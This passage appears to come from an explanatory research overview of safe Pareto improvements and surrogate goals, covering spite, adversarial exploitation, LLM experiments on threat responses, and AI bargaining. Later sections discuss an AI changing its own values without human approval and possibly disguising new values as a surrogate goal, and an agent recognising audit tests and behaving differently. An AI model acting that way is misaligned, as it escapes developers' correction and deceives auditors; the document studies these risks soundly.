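Much milder spite can rule out other SPIs. A change that adds g₁ to Player 1's ordinary payoff and g₂ to Player 2's helps a spiteful Player 2 only if g₂ is greater than s·g₁. In the altered version of Chicken, where every payoff is halved and then raised by 2.5, (1, 5) becomes (3, 5). Player 1 gains 2 and Player 2 gains nothing, so Player 2 is worse off in that outcome if he has any spite.

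A very spiteful player might still accept a lopsided change. If s is 2, Player 2 would accept (−8, −5) in place of the crash, because he gains 4 while Player 1 gains 1. But if both players have an s of 2, each values the crash at 9 and the fallback of (1, 1) at −1, so replacing the fallback with a crash is a Pareto improvement by their own values.

Spite also affects what players do by default. If s is above 5/7, Dare strictly dominates Swerve for Player 2. Anyone who designs an SPI from Player 2's ordinary payoffs then uses the wrong reduced game.

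The theory takes the parties' values as given, so reducing spite is a separate task. The Center on Long-Term Risk has another research agenda on how malicious traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge in language models, and how to steer them.

### How an adversary could exploit an SPI

A party could pretend to take part. If Aliceland disarms as agreed while Bobbesia secretly raises an army, Bobbesia gets 5 and Aliceland gets −5, which is worse than the −3 it would have got from war. The guarantee assumes that the change applies to everyone, but here it applies only to Aliceland. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's ex post verifiable promises protect against this, because a court or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce them. Bobbesia would have got between 0 and 2 by keeping its promise, so the penalty has to exceed 5 to deter it in every case. But a penalty after the invasion doesn't restore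 what Aliceland lost, so it would be safer for the countries to inspect each other first or to disarm in small steps.

An adversary could also forge evidence of a commitment, for example by showing others the code of a renegotiation program and then running something else. This breaks the assumption that parties can read each other's code, and DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé leave weaker assumptions to future work. One possible protection is a blockchain contract, where the code that everyone can read is also the code that runs, but this works only for things the contract controls, such as money. A sealed envelope proves that a party hasn't changed its announced move, but not that the party will act on it. For surrogate goals, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* again proposes AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

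The acceptable risk of forgery depends on the default. Suppose Aliceland gets −5 if it accepts a forged proof from Bobbesia. If war is otherwise certain, accepting leaves Aliceland 4 better off if the proof is genuine and 2 worse off if it is forged, so it should accept if the chance of forgery is below two thirds. But if each delegate would otherwise demand the desert with probability 1/4, a genuine SPI raises Aliceland's expected payoff only from 0.75 to 1, and it should accept only if the chance of forgery is below about 4 percent.

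Adversaries could also start disputes to collect the fallback. Suppose Country A holds a territory worth 100, each side would lose 30 by fighting a war, and Country B would have a 20 percent chance of winning. B expects 20 − 30 = −10 from a real war, so it leaves A alone. If A has promised to honour the result of a simulated war, B can challenge A without risking a loss and expect 20, while A's expected payoff falls from 100 to 80. B violates foreknowledge independence here, because the SPI was meant to replace wars that would have happened anyway and B would not have started this one without it.

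DiGiovanni protects against such perverse incentives by offering only fallbacks that are no better for the other party than conceding everything, which here would give B 0. A could therefore agree to call off the war only if B drops its claim, so B has no reason to make the claim.

This protection has a drawback when the parties really would have gone to war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60 percent and B's is 40 percent, so A expects 30 from fighting and B expects 10. Even a peaceful lottery with the same odds would leave both better off than a war. But under the renegotiation theorem's rule for fallbacks, A offers B exactly 10 and B offers A exactly 30. The only payoffs that both offers include are (30, 10), the same as from the war. To do better, at least one of them has to offer more than the rule requires, which again gives the other something to exploit.

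A surrogate goal fails if the threatener wants to do real harm, because it then values the damage as well as the leverage. In the earlier example, the rival expects $6 from threatening a business with $105 of negative ads and $8 from threatening to burn $100. If the rival also values each dollar of damage to the business at s dollars, threatening ads is worth an extra 0.4 × 300s = 120s, because the ads do $300 of damage and run 40 percent of the time. (The business loses the same amount by giving in to either threat, so that loss doesn't affect the comparison.) The rival prefers to threaten ads if 120s is more than 2, which is true if it values each dollar of damage at more than about 1.7 cents.

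The owner could make the surrogate threat cheaper. If s is 0.1, threatening ads is worth $18, so burning $75 would have to be as effective as running $105 of ads. But a threat that cheap would attract other rivals who would otherwise leave the business alone. The open-ended surrogate goal Baumann suggests doesn't solve this problem either, because this rival wants the damage itself.

Outsiders' reactions can help here. Baumann's model of private information includes third parties' reactions in a threatener's costs. If s is 0.1 and customers would respond to negative ads with a boycott that costs the rival more than $25, the rival goes back to threatening to burn money. However, the owner may not know how large these costs are.

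If s is above 0.35, the damage is worth more to the rival than the $105 it costs to inflict. The rival would then run the ads even if nobody could give in to a threat. No surrogate goal can redirect such an attack, so the business needs ordinary defences against it.

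## Will AI systems use safe Pareto improvements, and can present ones be made to?

People already let language models negotiate and make decisions for them, so researchers can test whether such systems can carry out an SPI. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with surrogate goals, trying to get models to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an equally expensive threat against the user. The researchers know of no earlier experiment on SPIs.

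### How the experiment worked

The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, then checked each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, wants a restaurant owner, David, to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model has to say whether the target should give in.

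The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because an agent that always refuses already treats both threats alike. Models also often gave in to harmless threats, in some cases as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that in the models' training text, a person who makes such a threat usually has some reason to think that the target cares. They therefore told the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to very effective ones, so the default behavior in the experiment is partly a result of these instructions.

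They then compared several ways to add the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and told the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user. Another method used the model three times, each time with no memory of the other steps:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost.
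3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if there was nothing to rewrite.

The steps are separate because a model given the surrogate threat directly might refuse more often, since refusing would not harm its user. In the third step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must give in equally often to surrogate and ordinary threats. The researchers also tried a version with a model trained specifically to do the rewriting.

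The remaining method was fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples. The researchers recorded how GPT-3.5 responded to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching threats to burn money. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. The training responses never mention surrogate goals and are written as though the threatener had made the ordinary threat. This worked surprisingly well, and better than training GPT-3.5 on responses from GPT-4, the stronger model.

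### Measuring a match between two probabilities

Most models don't respond to a threat the same way every time, so the researchers compared probabilities. Let p₀ be the chance that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of (p₁ − p₀)² over all scenarios, and a perfect match scores 0.

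Oesterheld and colleagues estimated each probability from 20 responses, so chance can affect the estimates a lot. Suppose a model gives in to the rumours 12 times out of 20 and to the burning 9 times. The squared difference is 0.15² = 0.0225. But with samples this small, chance alone would add about 0.0257, even if the true probabilities were equal. The researchers subtract this amount, so the estimate for the scenario is about −0.003. A true squared difference can't be negative, as this estimate is, but without the correction even a perfect method would appear to fail. A true average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

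To check for side effects, they also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn although nobody is making a threat, many of them about accidents or performance art. A model with a well-behaved surrogate goal should treat these as it did before. They ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness as well.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behavior when money might burn without a threat | Effect on standard tests |
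|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasons first, more than 10 if it doesn't | Large losses for some models |
| **Three steps** | Close | 1 to 5 points | None or very small |
| **Fine-tuning** | Closest | About 9 points | None or very small |

The simple prompt changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method did not measurably do so. The prompt's other side effects were hard to predict. With it, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did not. But GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about values and personality.

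Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, because it matches responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interferes less with the model's other behaviour. However, they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what current models can do.

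### How close is close enough?

A small mismatch in how often the agent gives in to each threat can change which one the rival makes. In the earlier example of the business owner, the rival expects $8 from threatening to burn $100 and $6 from threatening $105 of negative ads if the agent gives in to both threats 60 percent of the time. If the agent gives in to the threat to burn money only 57 percent of the time, the rival expects just $2.60 from it and goes back to threatening ads. To make up for this error of 3 percentage points, the owner would have to make burning about $92 as effective as $105 of ads.

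The experiment tested only how the target responds. It included no rival, so it couldn't show whether one would switch. Oesterheld and colleagues made the two threats equally effective for their cost, so a rival would have no reason to prefer burning money. They chose this version partly because they thought it would be harder to achieve.

They also don't claim to have found the rational way to respond to threats, or to have solved the problem outside simple scenarios. Each scenario has only two responses and an obvious ordinary threat to translate back to. A real target might respond to negative ads with positive ones, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that has no reason to react when someone burns banknotes. For such cases, the researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each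 type of threat.

### Would capable systems do this unaided?

In the experiment, people chose the surrogate goal and designed the procedure. An AI that adopts an SPI unaided has to think of it first. DiGiovanni expects sufficiently advanced AIs to do so, but doesn't consider it overwhelmingly likely, because AIs may become more capable in general without reasoning carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain. They might also think of SPIs only after a conflict has begun.

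Recent experiments give some reason for doubt about present models. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali 2026), Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a list of four, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Two of the four plans made every group better off than the fallback, so a random choice would have picked such a plan half the time.

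The proposer found a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 games, even though another representative had asked for one. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, it succeeded in 31 of 60. The voters did much better, approving all 37 plans that helped everyone. Whenever a plan would have reduced a group's points, that group's representative voted no.

So this model could recognise a Pareto improvement but rarely proposed one without help. Finding an SPI is harder, since the improvement has to hold whatever the parties would otherwise have done. But Ali tested only one model in one type of game, and adding a simple count had a large effect, which suggests a developer could fix much of the problem with little effort.

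Training models to bargain well may create another difficulty. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models learned to negotiate through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The share of their messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 3 to 23 percent in haggling over second-hand goods, and from 2 to 43 percent in job negotiations. These phrases aren't binding, but if the habit carried over to models that can make binding commitments, those models might lock in demands before considering an SPI.

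### Two ways to lose the option

DiGiovanni calls the loss of a future chance to use SPIs *lock-out*, and distinguishes two forms. In implementation lock-out, an early AI or its developers leave later systems unable to carry out an SPI. In incentive lock-out, every party can still carry one out, but at least one party no longer has a reason to join.

A sensible safety rule could cause implementation lock-out. Developers might forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval, because they worry that its values will drift from what they intended. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI can't adopt a surrogate goal, even if it faces further threats against the things its developers cared about. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI change its values if the new value is a surrogate goal and the AI has no way to check with humans.

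DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk depends on who decides whether the exception's conditions hold. An AI that wanted different values could describe them as a surrogate goal, or wrongly conclude that nobody was available to consult. The developers might instead leave the ban in place and let the AI change only its responses to threats, as in the three-step method. But the AI would then have to commit to giving in to threats that don't affect anything it values, and another rule might forbid that.

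Decisions that seem unrelated to SPIs can cause incentive lock-out. Suppose a company trains its AI to make tough, irrevocable demands and plans to add a surrogate goal later. Other parties may suspect that the company chose those demands because it expected the surrogate goal to protect it. They may then refuse to cooperate, even though the company is still technically able to add the goal.

DiGiovanni plans to collect scenarios like these and turn them into a checklist of warning signs for developers and AIs. A checklist might be the wrong tool if most of the danger comes from parties racing to commit first, which is hard to prevent, or from ignorance of SPIs. If the main problem is ignorance, including good explanations of SPIs in training data might be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to make the case to technical staff at AI companies for keeping SPIs available. For now,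 it will ask only for precautions that are easy to take.

### Could a better decision theory make SPIs unnecessary?

Some critics of the agenda expect capable agents to solve the problem without SPIs. These agents would choose a general policy while taking into account that others may predict it, as in updateless decision theory. They could then give in to threats just rarely enough that nobody gains by making them.

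In the earlier example of the business owner's agent, if the rival gains $80 when the agent gives in and loses $105 when it refuses, the threat pays off on average only if the agent gives in more than about 57 percent of the time. If the agent gives in 56 percent of the time, the rival loses an average of $1.40 per threat, so a rival who knows this has no reason to make one.

The same policy works when the parties are dividing something. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and A thinks an equal split is fair. If B demands 60, A accepts 82 percent of the time, so B expects 0.82 × 60 = 49.2, slightly less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. If B demands 80, A accepts 62 percent of the time, and B expects 49.6. B never gains by demanding more than A considers fair, and the parties still reach a deal most of the time.

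However, A and B may disagree about what is fair. Suppose B sincerely thinks it deserves 60, perhaps because it did more of the work. If B proposes that split, A refuses 18 percent of the time. If A proposes an equal split, B thinks A is asking for 10 more than its fair share, so it applies the same policy and accepts 79 percent of the time. A then gets 39.5 on average, slightly less than the 40 B considers fair. About one negotiation in five fails whoever makes the proposal, even though both agents follow the policy correctly and neither is trying to exploit the other.

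The policy also deters only those who know about it in time. B might lock in a demand for 60 because it expects A to give in, and learn too late that A refuses 18 percent of the time. The demand would have been irrational if B had known A's policy, but B had to guess. DiGiovanni regards the decision to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so agents that rely on it can still make incompatible commitments.

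An SPI could make these failures less harmful. Suppose a failed negotiation leads to a war that gives each party −100. To deter B from demanding 60, A needs to refuse that demand only 7 percent of the time. If B makes the demand anyway, it gets 48.8 on average and A gets 30.2. If the parties replace the war with a fallback that gives each of them 0, the same refusal rate gives B an average of 55.8, so B gains by demanding 60. A can restore the deterrent by refusing 17 percent of the time. If B still demands 60, it gets 49.8 on average and A gets 33.2, so both do better than under the threat of war. But because A has changed its policy, this is an improvement only on average. For an SPI, A would have to keep refusing at the old rate, and B would have to show that it isn't demanding 60 because of the fallback.

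Whether future AIs reason in this way may depend on the systems that come before them. DiGiovanni notes that an agent's views about decision theory don't correct themselves, since it judges any alternative by the standards it already has. If early AIs' views give them little reason to use SPIs, their successors might inherit those views.

### Testing how models reason about SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find clear mistakes in how current models handle SPIs. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a February workshop stressed the value of looking for unambiguously bad behavior, and this advice shaped the agenda the Center published in April.

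Some of the planned tests concern what models recommend. One could ask a model to advise a company whose AI is about to make an irrevocable demand for 60 percent of a contested resource. The model would fail if it endorsed the demand without considering safer alternatives, even if the user had asked it to. Other tests would check whether the model can recognise an SPI after reading a definition, whether it rejects SPIs because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, and whether it treats disputed claims in the theory as settled. A model could also fail by rushing into a high-stakes decision when it had the time and tools to learn more.

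DiGiovanni wants to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that can appoint further agents, and finally use complex simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The agenda cites one preliminary example of a failure. The Center has since posted a brief report on its first tests of how willing models are to make commitments. DiGiovanni's guide for collaborators, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which behavior counts as unambiguously bad.

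A party can have good reasons to refuse an SPI, so a model that declines one isn't necessarily making a mistake. The tests therefore target narrow errors instead of general bargaining style. Training a model to be wary of all commitments could backfire, because SPIs are themselves commitments and some may have to be made early.

Critics also question whether researchers can learn anything about much more powerful models by testing today's. DiGiovanni concedes that it is unclear how well the results will transfer, and expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. The argument for testing anyway is that researchers will get better at designing tests, and that AI companies are more likely to act on concrete examples. If the Center learns little from the tests, it will put more effort into theory.

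The Center also hopes to delegate some of that theoretical work to AI assistants. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. To track this, the Center is building a benchmark whose tasks include finding errors in flawed proofs, reproducing unpublished results, and noticing when a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, partly because training on it might improve models' conceptual reasoning in general, which could also have harmful uses.

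### What would make an AI's commitment credible?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that agents make only fully credible commitments. The Center acknowledges that real commitments won't be fully credible, but doesn't expect this to change which interventions are most promising. For surrogate goals, however, even a slight suspicion that the goal is fake can lead a rival to make the original threat instead, and Baumann points out that only the target knows whether its surrogate goal is genuine.

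According to DiGiovanni, one way for an AI to commit credibly is to deploy another agent that has to follow instructions others can audit. The three-step method suits this approach because an auditor can read the instructions for each step and check that the last step contains no hint that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning leaves no such instructions, because the surrogate goal exists only in the model's parameters, and nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from those.

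An auditor could instead test the agent's behavior. The auditor would need roughly 2,000 trials with each type of threat to tell a 60 percent chance of giving in from a 57 percent chance. That would be impossible with a human negotiator but fairly easy with software. But the agent might recognise the tests and respond differently to real threats.

The rival also needs to know that it faces the same agent the auditor examined. The owner could pass the audit and then deploy a different model, or add a line to the first step that makes it miss every threat to burn money. A host that both sides trust could prevent this by running the approved version itself. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiating over a successor submit their programs to a central server, which could serve as that host.

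The owner might also overrule the agent. When the rival threatens to burn money, the agent may recommend giving in, which costs the owner $80, while refusing costs nothing. The owner will therefore be tempted to overrule it, and the rival knows this. Yet developers have good reasons to let people override AI systems, especially while those systems still make serious mistakes. The owner could keep that power but leave a deposit of more than $80 with the host. The host would record the agent's decisions and pay out the deposit if the owner overturned one. The owner could then still stop the agent in an emergency, but would no longer profit by overruling it when it gave in.
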